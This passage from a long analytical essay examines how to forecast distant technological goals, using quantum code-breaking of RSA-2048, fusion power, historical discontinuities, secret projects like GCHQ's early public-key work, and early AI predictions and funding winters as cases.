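Mosca now helps to run the longest series of forecasts on the subject. Every year since 2019, he and his colleagues have surveyed experts for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, asking how likely somebody is to build a quantum computer that can factor RSA-2048 within 24 hours. The experts choose ranges, such as 30% to 70%, rather than exact numbers. The headline figures are averages, not medians. Averaging the lower ends of the ranges gives a pessimistic figure, and averaging the upper ends gives an optimistic one.

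Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, put the chance of such a machine within ten years at 19% to 34%. In the latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026, the figure rose to 28% to 49%, with 51% to 70% for fifteen years. The sizes of the panels come from Ivezic (2026), a quantum-security consultant who reviewed the latest edition:

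| Edition | Experts | Average chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | up to 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19% to 34% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28% to 49% |

If one of the 26 experts moves from the range ending at 30% to the one ending at 70%, the optimistic average rises by 40/26, or about 1.5 points. It would take about ten such moves to raise it by fifteen points, so Ivezic exaggerates in warning that, with so few experts and such wide ranges, a shift by two or three people can produce dramatic changes. The smaller panel cannot explain the whole rise either. Even if the 2025 panel was the 2024 panel minus six people whose answers had all counted as zero, the average would have risen only from 34% to 42%. Some experts must have become more optimistic, or more optimistic people must have joined.

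The chance that experts give of a useful machine within ten years has risen since 2023. It would have stayed the same from one edition to the next if they had always thought such machines were ten years away. But the panels of 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than later panels did, so expectations also slipped for a while. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip to a general reassessment after the pandemic, when investors had become more cautious and some research had paused. That may be right, but the early panels may equally have been too hopeful.

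The survey's organisers have a commercial interest in the answer. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca and Piani's company, evolutionQ, sells products that protect against quantum attacks. The organisers choose which experts to ask but don't control their answers. None of the 26 experts in the latest edition was based in China, although the report names China as the country most likely to challenge North America's lead within five years.

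### Extrapolating the hardware

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, tried to forecast progress from data instead of opinion. They collected published figures for quantum computers and based their main forecast on 39 reports of superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020. They kept only the figures that set a new record for the most physical qubits or the lowest two-qubit gate error rate. They then fitted a trend to each measure, assuming that both would keep improving by a constant percentage every year.

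To combine the two trends, they worked out how many physical qubits the surface code would need to make one logical qubit with an error rate of one in 10¹⁸. If p is the error rate of the physical gates, their formula is

physical qubits per logical qubit = (4 × log(√10 × p / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01 / p) + 1)²

With p at 0.1%, the first logarithm (to base 10) is 15.5 and the second is 1. The bracket is then 4 × 15.5 + 1 = 63, so each logical qubit needs 63², or 3,969, physical qubits. With p at 0.01%, each needs only 900. A machine with 101 physical qubits and an error rate of 0.1% counts as 101/3,969, or about 0.03 of a logical qubit. Counting fractions made it possible to track progress before anyone had built one logical qubit of this quality.

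Sevilla and Riedel assumed that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 4,100 logical qubits, or two for every binary digit plus a few more. To see how uncertain the trend was, they resampled their data 1,000 times and refitted the trend each time. It reached 4,100 before mid-2039 in 5% of these runs, and the median date was early 2050. They therefore put the chance of a machine able to break RSA-2048 before 2039 at less than 5%.

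They regarded this as a limit on how fast progress was likely to be, not as their own prediction, because they had used only the best results, ignored signs that larger machines tend to have worse error rates, and assumed that exponential improvement would last for decades. They also admitted that the choice of data mattered a great deal. When they used only data from 2014 onwards, the earliest plausible dates were much sooner.

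C. Jess Riedel checked the forecast in September 2024, after Google's experiment with larger surface codes, and reported the result on his blog, foreXiv, and in a comment on Aaronson's *Quantum fault-tolerance milestones dropping like atoms*. The model had predicted between 0.02 and 0.3 logical qubits for 2024, and Google's machine reached about 0.03. Riedel was pleased but conceded that the match was "perhaps not impressive", since only four years had passed and the range was wide. The result was near the bottom of a range that he and Sevilla had considered optimistic. If the trend continued, he expected only about three logical qubits of this quality by 2034.

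### The shrinking target

The hardware forecast has done well so far, but the estimated hardware needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen. In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå estimated that it would take 20 million physical qubits. In 2025 Gidney reduced this to less than a million. He built on a method by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher that factors the number with 1,730 logical qubits, less than half as many as Sevilla and Riedel had assumed. Gidney, posting on a web forum as Strilanc, said his own design uses 1,400 logical qubits. The calculation would take about a week, according to *Predicting 2030*, a consultant's forecast.

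In February 2026 Iceberg Quantum published the Pinnacle Architecture, as *The Quantum Utility Map* calls it, a design for breaking RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. It replaces the surface code with LDPC codes, which fit more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones. But LDPC codes require comparing qubits that are far apart, while the surface code compares only neighbours. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson found the claim entirely plausible, though he had not checked the details. He thought connecting distant qubits would be especially hard for superconducting machines and less so for trapped-ion machines.

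The newest estimate, from late October 2026, is lower still. In *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*, Farkas (2026) reports that the French company Alice & Bob has designed a machine with 22,593 "cat" qubits. Each of these qubits, named after Schrödinger's cat, consists of photons trapped in a tiny metal box. Qubits are prone to two main kinds of error. A bit flip swaps 0 and 1, while a phase flip disturbs the relation between the two parts of the blend. Cat qubits make bit flips exponentially rarer but phase flips modestly more common, so most of the error correction can target phase flips.

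| Estimate | Physical qubits | Run time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Surface code, physical error rate of 0.1% |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | About a week | Surface code, same error rate, fewer logical qubits |
| Iceberg Quantum, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | Not given in Aaronson's summary | LDPC codes, with links between distant qubits |
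| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits, with their own error rates and error correction |

Nobody has built any of these machines. The designs rely on different kinds of hardware, so the one with the fewest qubits is not necessarily the easiest to build. Alice & Bob's estimate has not been peer reviewed, and the company makes cat qubits, so it has a reason to want a low number.

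Gidney's 2025 machine would be about a twentieth of the size of the 2019 one but take about twenty times as long. The 2019 machine would use twenty million qubits for eight hours, or 160 million qubit-hours, and the 2025 machine would use a million qubits for a week, or 168 million qubit-hours. The smaller machine is still a real advance for an attacker who wants one valuable key and can wait a week for it, but it would not help much with breaking thousands of keys. Farkas reports a similar trade-off for cat qubits, where ten linked machines with a total of 610,530 qubits could finish in an hour and a quarter.

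The fairest comparisons are between estimates for the same kind of hardware. Two sets of such estimates have fallen without requiring better physical qubits. Gidney's two estimates assume the same error rate and qubit layout, yet the number of qubits needed fell by a factor of more than twenty in six years. Alice & Bob's estimates for cat qubits fell from 350,000 in 2023 to 22,593, a factor of about fifteen in three years.

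This is why a forecast based on hardware alone could get the date wrong even if it predicted the hardware correctly. Sevilla and Riedel's target of 4,100 logical qubits corresponds to about 16 million physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1%. By the same measure, a million physical qubits make about 250 logical ones, and 100,000 make about 25. Riedel's figures imply growth of about a hundredfold per decade, from 0.03 logical qubits in 2024 to 3 in 2034. At that rate, the median date for the original target is about 2050, but the million-qubit machine Gidney described in 2025 would arrive in about 2044, and Iceberg Quantum's 100,000-qubit machine in about 2039. These dates are rough, especially the last, because Sevilla and Riedel's formula assumes the surface code. Still, better designs may have brought the median forward by about ten years without any change in the hardware trend.

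Rivest's estimate for RSA-129 had failed for the same reason, since he allowed for a very fast computer but not for better methods. The falling estimates are also hard to extrapolate, because there are only a few of them and the fall has to stop somewhere. Every logical qubit needs at least one physical qubit, and Gidney's design still has 1,400 logical qubits. Survey respondents could not easily allow for the fall either. Ivezic points out that Iceberg Quantum's design and several other reductions appeared just after the 2025 survey closed, so the survey's figures were out of date when readers saw them.

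Forecasters may also have chosen the wrong code by focusing on RSA. Elliptic-curve cryptography resists ordinary computers so well that people use it with 256-bit keys, compared with 2048 bits for RSA. But the resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mostly on the length of the key, so the shorter keys are easier for a quantum computer to break. According to Ivezic, Google's 2026 estimate for elliptic-curve keys is roughly half the number of physical qubits needed for RSA at a comparable level of security. Half of Gidney's figure of under a million would be less than about 500,000.

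Alice & Bob's design for elliptic-curve keys takes slightly more qubits than its design for RSA-2048, 29,588, but finishes in 62 minutes instead of three days. Shaw, an industry analyst, concludes in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* that using RSA-2048 as the main benchmark now looks "materially misguided". Mosca's forecast, the yearly survey and Sevilla and Riedel's model all use that benchmark, so all three could be accurate about RSA-2048 and still give a misleading idea of when quantum computers will first break a code people rely on.

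### Aaronson and the year 2029

Aaronson used to tell people that large, reliable quantum computers were not imminent, and now says that they plausibly are. He denies having reversed himself, and enjoyed a friend's parody of the complaint, in which someone asks why he said he was 35 ten years ago and says he is 45 now. He says he has been confident in the theory for 25 years and has always said he didn't know how long the machines would take to build.

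Aaronson's *And yet quantum computing continues to progress* (April 2024) traced improvements in his preferred component measure, the reliability of two-qubit gates. In the late 1990s, a success rate of about 50% would have been impressive. Google had reached about 99.5% by 2019, and the best reports in early 2024 were about 99.9%. He thought error correction would start to become practical at about 99.99%. The error rate had therefore fallen from about one in two to one in a thousand, which on a logarithmic scale is about three-quarters of the way to the required one in ten thousand. He added that engineers would still have to maintain that reliability in a machine with millions of qubits.

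From this he concluded that it would be surprising if, within the next decade, nobody could build a machine with hundreds of logical qubits that could run millions of gates. Such a machine would not break RSA-2048, which takes billions of gates even in Gidney's design. That September he wrote that useful quantum computers should arrive within a decade if progress continued at its recent rate, and he stressed that condition.

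Riedel objected that his own trend implied only about three very reliable logical qubits by then. Aaronson replied that he would count a machine as useful if it had about 100 logical qubits and an error rate of one in a million. Riedel agreed that such a machine was probably achievable by 2034, but doubted that anyone would learn much from it. They disagreed more about what "useful" meant than about the hardware. Similar disagreements may explain why people remember some older forecasts as failures.

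After the hardware results of 2025, Aaronson wrote that he now took the companies' plans for 2028 and 2029 more seriously. Designs that need fewer qubits seem to have influenced him less. When Iceberg Quantum's appeared, he said he had already assumed that better error-correcting codes would reduce the number of qubits needed, and guessed that the design might bring the date forward by a few months. In April 2026, Ivezic reported in *Aaronson Warns* that Aaronson had said hardware experts now expected a code-breaking machine by around 2029. Aaronson was passing on other people's forecasts, and some of those people work for companies that need to attract investors.

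Other dated forecasts are later and vary widely. *Predicting 2030* forecasts that somebody will break RSA-2048 in 2030, give or take two years. Project Eleven, a company that works on protecting cryptocurrencies from quantum attack, gives 2033 as its main forecast in *The Quantum Threat to Blockchains*, with alternatives of 2030 and 2042. *Timelines* predicts the first commercial uses between 2035 and 2040, but assumes they will need several million physical qubits.

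Some critics still doubt that the machines will ever work. Dyakonov's technical objection is that describing the state of 1,000 qubits takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are particles in the observable universe, and he thinks no engineer could control so many. Bernstein answers that a laptop producing 1,000 random bits could produce any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different strings, each with its own probability, but only has to handle 1,000 bits. Dyakonov's argument would also rule out Google's 2024 processor, which works even though describing its 105 qubits takes about 4 × 10³¹ numbers. Dyakonov's article originally claimed that nobody had discussed how precise the operations would have to be. He withdrew this claim a week after Bernstein wrote to him, when readers pointed out papers that discussed the question.

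Other doubters accept the theory but think the hardware is further from breaking codes than optimists suggest. In *Landscape of Quantum Computing in 2024*, which charts existing machines against what code-breaking requires, Jaques argued that one leading machine could not break RSA even if it were 200,000 times bigger, because errors that strike many qubits together would defeat the error correction. Experts in the Global Risk Institute's latest survey also disagreed widely. Six of the 26 put the chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years above 70%, while seven put it at 5% or less.

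## When does distance from a goal tell us how long it will take?

Nobody has publicly broken RSA-2048 in the 32 years since Shor showed how a quantum computer could do it. According to the argument from present distance, we can learn little from this about when somebody will break it. We can test the argument by imagining a forecaster who knows nothing about qubits or error rates, only how long people have tried without success.

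### What failure so far implies

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for things that have not happened yet. If people have tried for n years without success, the chance that they succeed within the next k years is

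k / (n + k + 1)

With n = 32 and k = 10, this is 10/43, or 23%. The rule gives even odds of success within another 33 years.

The formula comes from multiplying the chances of failure year by year. After 32 failures, the chance of another is 33/34, then 34/35, and so on up to 42/43 for the tenth year. Most of the numbers cancel, which leaves a 33/43 chance that all ten years end in failure.

Laplace's rule makes strong assumptions. It treats each year as a separate attempt with the same chance of success, as if nobody learned from failure and funding never changed. It assumes that, before anyone tried, every yearly chance from 0% to 100% was equally likely. It also assumes that the goal is possible, since the chance of success it gives approaches 100% over a long enough period.

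The assumption about the starting chance is the most serious problem. In 1994 the rule would have given a 50% chance that someone would build a code-breaking quantum computer within a year, and a 91% chance within ten years. Hardly anyone who has worked on an ambitious research project would believe those odds.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) kept the structure of the rule but changed the starting point. He was estimating when AI might match people at virtually any mental task, but his method applies to any long research effort. The forecaster chooses when serious work began, what counts as one attempt, how likely the first attempt was to succeed, and how quickly to lose confidence after each failure. Davidson calls the result "semi-informative" because the forecaster bases these choices on the history of other research, but not on how close the technology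 seems to be.

Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in N. In Davidson's preferred version, the chance of success in the next k years is then k / (N + n + k − 1), and Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. For RSA-2048, the formula gives:

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next ten years, after 32 failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 23% |
| 1 in 20 | 16% |
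| 1 in 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

Years of failure should lower a forecast sharply only if the forecaster expected quick success. Someone who gave a 1 in 2 chance of success in the first year should, after 32 years of failure, give 1 in 34 for the coming year, while someone who started at 1 in 300 should give 1 in 332. Davidson draws the same conclusion about AI. A forecaster who gives a very low chance for the next decade must either have thought the problem extremely hard from the beginning or know something else about it.

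The starting chance is mostly guesswork. Davidson lists eleven ambitious scientific and technical efforts, which took a median of 75 years to complete. A starting chance of 1 in 76 gives even odds of success within 75 years, and for RSA-2048 it implies about a 9% chance over the next ten years. That figure may be too high, because a list of completed projects leaves out the ones that failed. Experts in the Global Risk Institute's latest survey gave an average of 28% to 49%. If they are right to be so much more optimistic, it must be because of what they know about the machines.

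Counting calendar years also leaves out how much work people do in them. When Davidson measured attempts by researchers' time instead, his central estimate of the probability of AI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%, and when he measured them by computing power, it rose to 15%. Both inputs were growing quickly, so he expected far more attempts in the coming years than in the same number of past years. Investment in quantum computing has also grown quickly, which is a reason to think the table is too pessimistic.

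Davidson also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, they gave results within a factor of two of his simpler models, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for there being only one.

These models deliberately leave out how close the goal is, and Davidson admits that this makes their short-term predictions too high. Laplace's rule gives a 3% chance that someone will break RSA-2048 in 2027. Anyone who compares processors of a few hundred physical qubits with designs that need many thousands would give the public projects a much lower chance. We can therefore learn something about the near future from the present distance to a goal, but how much we can learn about the next ten or twenty years depends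 on the goal.

### When the gap is a good guide

A crew that has dug six kilometres of a ten-kilometre tunnel at a kilometre a year will probably need about four more years. The estimate works because the crew gets closer to the far side gradually, digging is the slow part of the job, and the crew knows what work remains.

Distance would be a poor guide to time if the crew measured its progress by the access roads it had paved, because paving is not what delays the project. It would also fail if an underground river lay ahead that nobody knew how to cross. Someone who counted the trains coming through would record zero until the tunnel, rails and signals were all ready.

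The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic resembled the first train. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how passenger liners had become gradually faster for about eighty years. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. But an aeroplane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to make the crossing, and early ones flew only hundreds of feet. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the best liner. A forecaster could not have predicted this from records of ocean crossings, but could have from records of aircraft range and speed.

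A missing idea held back progress on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists found the first one in 1911, and over the next 75 years the record temperature rose by about 0.4 degrees a year, to around 30 kelvin. Most physicists thought the standard theory ruled out superconductivity at much higher temperatures. In 1986 two researchers who had given up on metal alloys found a superconductor among ceramics, and the next year a related ceramic worked above 90 kelvin. At the old rate, that rise would have taken more than 140 years. Physicists could measure the distance in degrees accurately, but it didn't tell them how long the rise would take because the old rate reflected progress with alloys.

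Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists routinely find a step that the present method can't manage and wrongly conclude that the goal is out of reach, when engineers need only one method that works. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once. Each had serious obstacles, but the project could succeed even if some of them failed.

Having alternative methods for each step can greatly raise the chance of reaching a goal. Suppose a goal requires five steps and engineers have one method for each, with a 50% chance of working. The chance that all five work is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With two independent methods for each step, the chance of completing a step rises to 75%, and the chance of completing all five rises to 24%. With four independent methods for each step, the chance of completing all five is 72%.

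Methods are not independent if they rely on the same difficult step. Gwern accepts that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole technology. He compares two proposed ways of producing a human genome to order. One is to repeatedly turn stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, which he thinks can probably be done in only one way. The other is to assemble the DNA from scratch, for which there are many competing techniques. He bets on assembly, although the stem-cell approach had a considerable head start.

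### Fusion

Fusion power is a hard case for predicting dates by measuring components. Physicists have tracked one component measure for more than half a century. For decades it improved about as fast as computer chips did, but no power plant followed.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, as the Sun does. The easiest fuel is a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, which must be heated until it turns into plasma, a gas of charged particles. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out that in a useful reactor, the fuel must be hot and dense enough, and keep its heat long enough, for fusion to release at least as much energy as it takes to heat the fuel. Physicists multiply the density, the temperature and the time to get the triple product.

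Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, collect the published results. These are some of them for tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the plasma in place with magnets. The projected figures are the peak values in their original survey, Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, with the newer dates:

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
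|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET, Britain | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2027 (projected) | SPARC, United States | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, France | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

Between 1969 and 1991 the record doubled about every eighteen months. A forecaster who extended that trend in 1991 would have expected somebody to reach ITER's projected level in about 1997, more than forty years before the current target. Instead, the 1995 tokamak record still stood when Wurzel and Hsu published their update in August 2025.

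The usual explanation is that each further improvement needed a much larger and more expensive machine. Wurzel and Hsu put the cost of ITER at more than $25 billion. The trend in factoring records also flattened, because people stopped increasing the effort they put into it. In both cases, the main limit on progress changed from technique to funding, which the graph did not measure.

The triple product can also mislead about the physics. MagLIF, an American experiment that compresses fuel inside a metal cylinder, passed 10²¹, more than any tokamak has achieved. On a graph of records, it appears to reach the line where a tokamak would produce as much energy as its heating supplied. But that line assumes a temperature of about 20 keV, and Wurzel and Hsu warn that MagLIF's fuel was far too cold, at 2.6 keV. Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither density nor time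 can make up for a low temperature.

Forecasts of when fusion will arrive have a poor record. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Under an American government plan of 1976, a demonstration reactor was possible by 1990 with generous funding and might never be built without it. In 1980 Congress passed a law that called for a demonstration plant around the turn of the century, but never provided the money. Wurzel and Hsu gave ITER's projected date as 2035 in 2021 and as 2039 in 2025, fourteen years away both times. The projected date for SPARC, a smaller private machine, slipped from 2025 to 2027.

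Fusion researchers did reach one famous goal, ignition. The National Ignition Facility in California fires lasers at a target holding a capsule of fuel the size of a peppercorn. Its managers had aimed for ignition by 2012. On 5 December 2022 a shot released 1.5 times as much energy as the lasers had delivered to the target, the first time a controlled fusion experiment had released more energy than its target received. By April 2025 a shot had released 4.13 times as much.

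This is still a long way from a power plant, and as 2026 ends, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. The lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver about two, so even the 2025 shot released only about 3% of the energy drawn. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical laser plant would probably have to release at least 100 times the energy that the lasers deliver to the target, and a magnetic one at least 20 times the energy supplied to heat the plasma. A plant also needs walls that survive years of radiation, a way to make its own tritium, and a price that customers will pay.

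The triple product measured distance from a burning plasma fairly well, but people wanted to know the distance from affordable electricity. Tokamaks, lasers and most of the dozen or so other designs share the same unsolved problems with materials and fuel, so having many routes is weaker grounds for expecting one to succeed than Gwern's argument might suggest. Wurzel and Hsu, who both worked for an American agency that funds energy research at the time, argue that newer private projects might go faster because they aim for cheaper machines and can use what physicists have learned since the 1950s. Their argument is reasonable, but nobody has yet confirmed it with a power plant.

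Fusion is a less discouraging comparison for quantum computers than it first appears. A fusion plant has to run cheaply for decades to compete with gas and solar power, but a government that wanted to read one important message could afford to build an expensive, unreliable quantum computer that ran for only a week.

### How often progress jumps

Progress can also come faster than a trend predicts, as it did with superconductors. Kokotajlo recommended AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) as a fairer sample than famous quotations. It measures each jump by how many years of ordinary progress arrived at once. If a record stood at 600 and had been rising by two a year, and five years later somebody reached 800, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

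The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic:

| Size of the largest jump | Trends | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39% |
| At least 100 years, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 | 32% |

The share of trends with enormous leaps in AI Impacts (2019), 32%, cannot be applied to all technologies, because the researchers began by looking for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump. They used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered rewards, and then looked for data on something each invention should have improved. They acknowledge that they had no formal procedure for choosing cases and that the cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. They treat 32% as a loose upper limit for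 similar trends, although they may have missed some jumps because they studied certain trends only for short periods.

The 32% is also the share of trends that jumped at any point in the period studied, which for buildings began before the pyramids. On average, a trend had about one large, clear jump every thousand years, or a 1% chance in any decade. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of these would pass a stricter check, which would leave about 4 in 50, or 8%.

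Whether a jump appears can depend on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, but Grace found no clear sign that they were a cheaper way to blow things up. Measures of a single feature, such as a ship's size or a gun's reach, jumped much more often than other measures. The German gun that shelled Paris in 1918 fired its shells about 25 miles up, while the previous record she knew of was about one mile. She suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody had wanted one because it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

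Some of the jumps were predictable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so by Grace's rough calculation it has to start out at about 7,000 knots to cross an ocean. The fastest aircraft crossing the Atlantic in the 1950s were far slower. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aircraft could have predicted a sudden jump in the speed of transatlantic weapons, because a slower missile could not make the crossing. The record for quantum factoring has been flat, but it could jump in a similar way if error rates keep falling.

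Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters should expect progress to stay fast after a jump rather than return to its old rate.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

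Everything so far assumes that forecasters know the present state of the technology. In February 1939 Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner explained the splitting of uranium in *Nature*, where anyone could read it. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb, and told only the British authorities. The true amount was many times larger, but earlier estimates, for ordinary uranium, had run to tonnes. The new estimate made a bomb look much more practical to the few officials who saw it, while everyone else still had the old figures.

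Yudkowsky argues that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, and that nuclear energy probably still felt fifty years away to people outside the project when Fermi's reactor was already running. In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Aird agrees that very few people knew, but adds that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons programmes, and that Soviet leaders knew about the American and German ones. He has found no clear evidence of what scientists who didn't know about the programmes expected. They may have thought a bomb was decades away, or thought it was likely and said nothing.

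A secret project can be revealed when scientists stop publishing on a subject. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for responses to his work on fission and found that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on it. He wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Their silence was informative because they had been publishing eagerly on fission three years earlier. If a field has always been secret, or never attracted interest, an absence of news is little evidence of a hidden project.

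Code-breaking agencies have kept inventions secret. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, described how two people might communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, essentially the system that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1977 as RSA. GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997. Someone without access to GCHQ's work who tried to judge in 1975 how far away public-key encryption was would not have known that Cocks had already solved the problem.

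Aaronson warns that quantum researchers may already be withholding estimates of how many qubits it takes to break real codes, so as not to help adversaries. One of his readers objected that anyone able to build a code-breaking machine could work out the requirements without help. That is probably true, but the secrecy could still mislead forecasters. Much of the recent progress towards breaking RSA-2048 has come from designs that need fewer qubits. If new designs were kept secret, the published requirement would stop falling, and outsiders could easily and wrongly conclude that researchers had run out of ideas.

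As of 2026, companies are still publishing lower estimates. The possibility of secrecy is not evidence of a breakthrough, because an agency with nothing to hide would have been just as quiet as GCHQ was when it hid an invention.

### Questions about a distant goal

When someone claims that a technology is a long way off, it is worth asking the following questions, some of which Gwern also recommends:

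- Does the claim concern next year or the next twenty years?
- What measure is the claim based on, and does the goal actually depend on it?
- If the measure is a trend, who will pay for the next improvement?
- What else has to work before there is any visible result, and how far along is it?
- Is the obstacle a law of nature, or a limit of the methods people use now?
- How many ways are there around the hardest step, and do they all depend on the same thing?
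- If somebody had already come much closer, would we know?

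## How well have such comparisons served in predicting AI?

Most of these questions are harder to answer for artificial intelligence than for code-breaking, because people disagree about the goal. Anyone can check a claim to have factored RSA-2048, but there is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any mental work a person can. Forecasters have still been giving dates for AGI since the 1950s, and their record includes both hype and wrongful dismissal.

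### Early promises

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints some of them. They predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They had some grounds for confidence, since one program was already designing small electric motors for a manufacturer and another played a fair game of draughts.

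A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than predicted. The predicted theorem came about as late, in 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1930s.

In the email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), a philosopher asked Simon where he had published the chess prediction. Simon replied that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again. His view is defensible if he only meant to predict what computers would eventually do. But the chess prediction also included a date, and it missed even Mullins's generous margin by 27 years.

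Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts. These are some of the best known:

| Forecast | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not by 1980, and not yet |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines improve their own design and tackle the hardest scientific problems | 1978 | Not by 1978 |
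| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Not by the 1990s |

Good, a British mathematician and wartime code-breaker, kept changing his forecast for AI. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected machines to take over science in 1978, 16 years later. In 1970 he expected a machine cleverer than any human in about 24 years, in 1994, give or take ten years.

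Some of the famous promises look less foolish in context. Simon went on to say in 1960 that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, because machines would be relatively worse at them. Another, bolder promise may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would arrive in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got at least one basic fact wrong, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

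The people who made these promises were also more optimistic than their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that the survey respondents were more pessimistic than the people who made six well-known early statements. A history of AI forecasting based on those statements has the same selection effect as a list of experts who dismissed the aeroplane.

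### The funding cuts

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which paid for much of Britain's academic research, asked James Lighthill to review AI research. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician who did not work on AI. He wrote in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) that most researchers admitted disappointment, but respected scientists still told him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

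Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves to choose from, so looking four moves ahead means considering 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences, and looking eight moves ahead means about two trillion. For the same reason, programs that worked on a few toy blocks became hopelessly slow on larger problems, and a faster computer could search only a little further ahead.

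British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. DARPA, the American military research agency, also cut its support in the early 1970s. Historians disagree about how much this mattered outside a few large laboratories. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the research community kept growing, and membership of its main American society almost tripled between 1973 and 1978.

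The next collapse followed a commercial boom. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One saved the computer maker Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but many programs were expensive to maintain and failed on unusual cases. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* dates the real "AI winter", a period of lost funding and interest, to the late 1980s.

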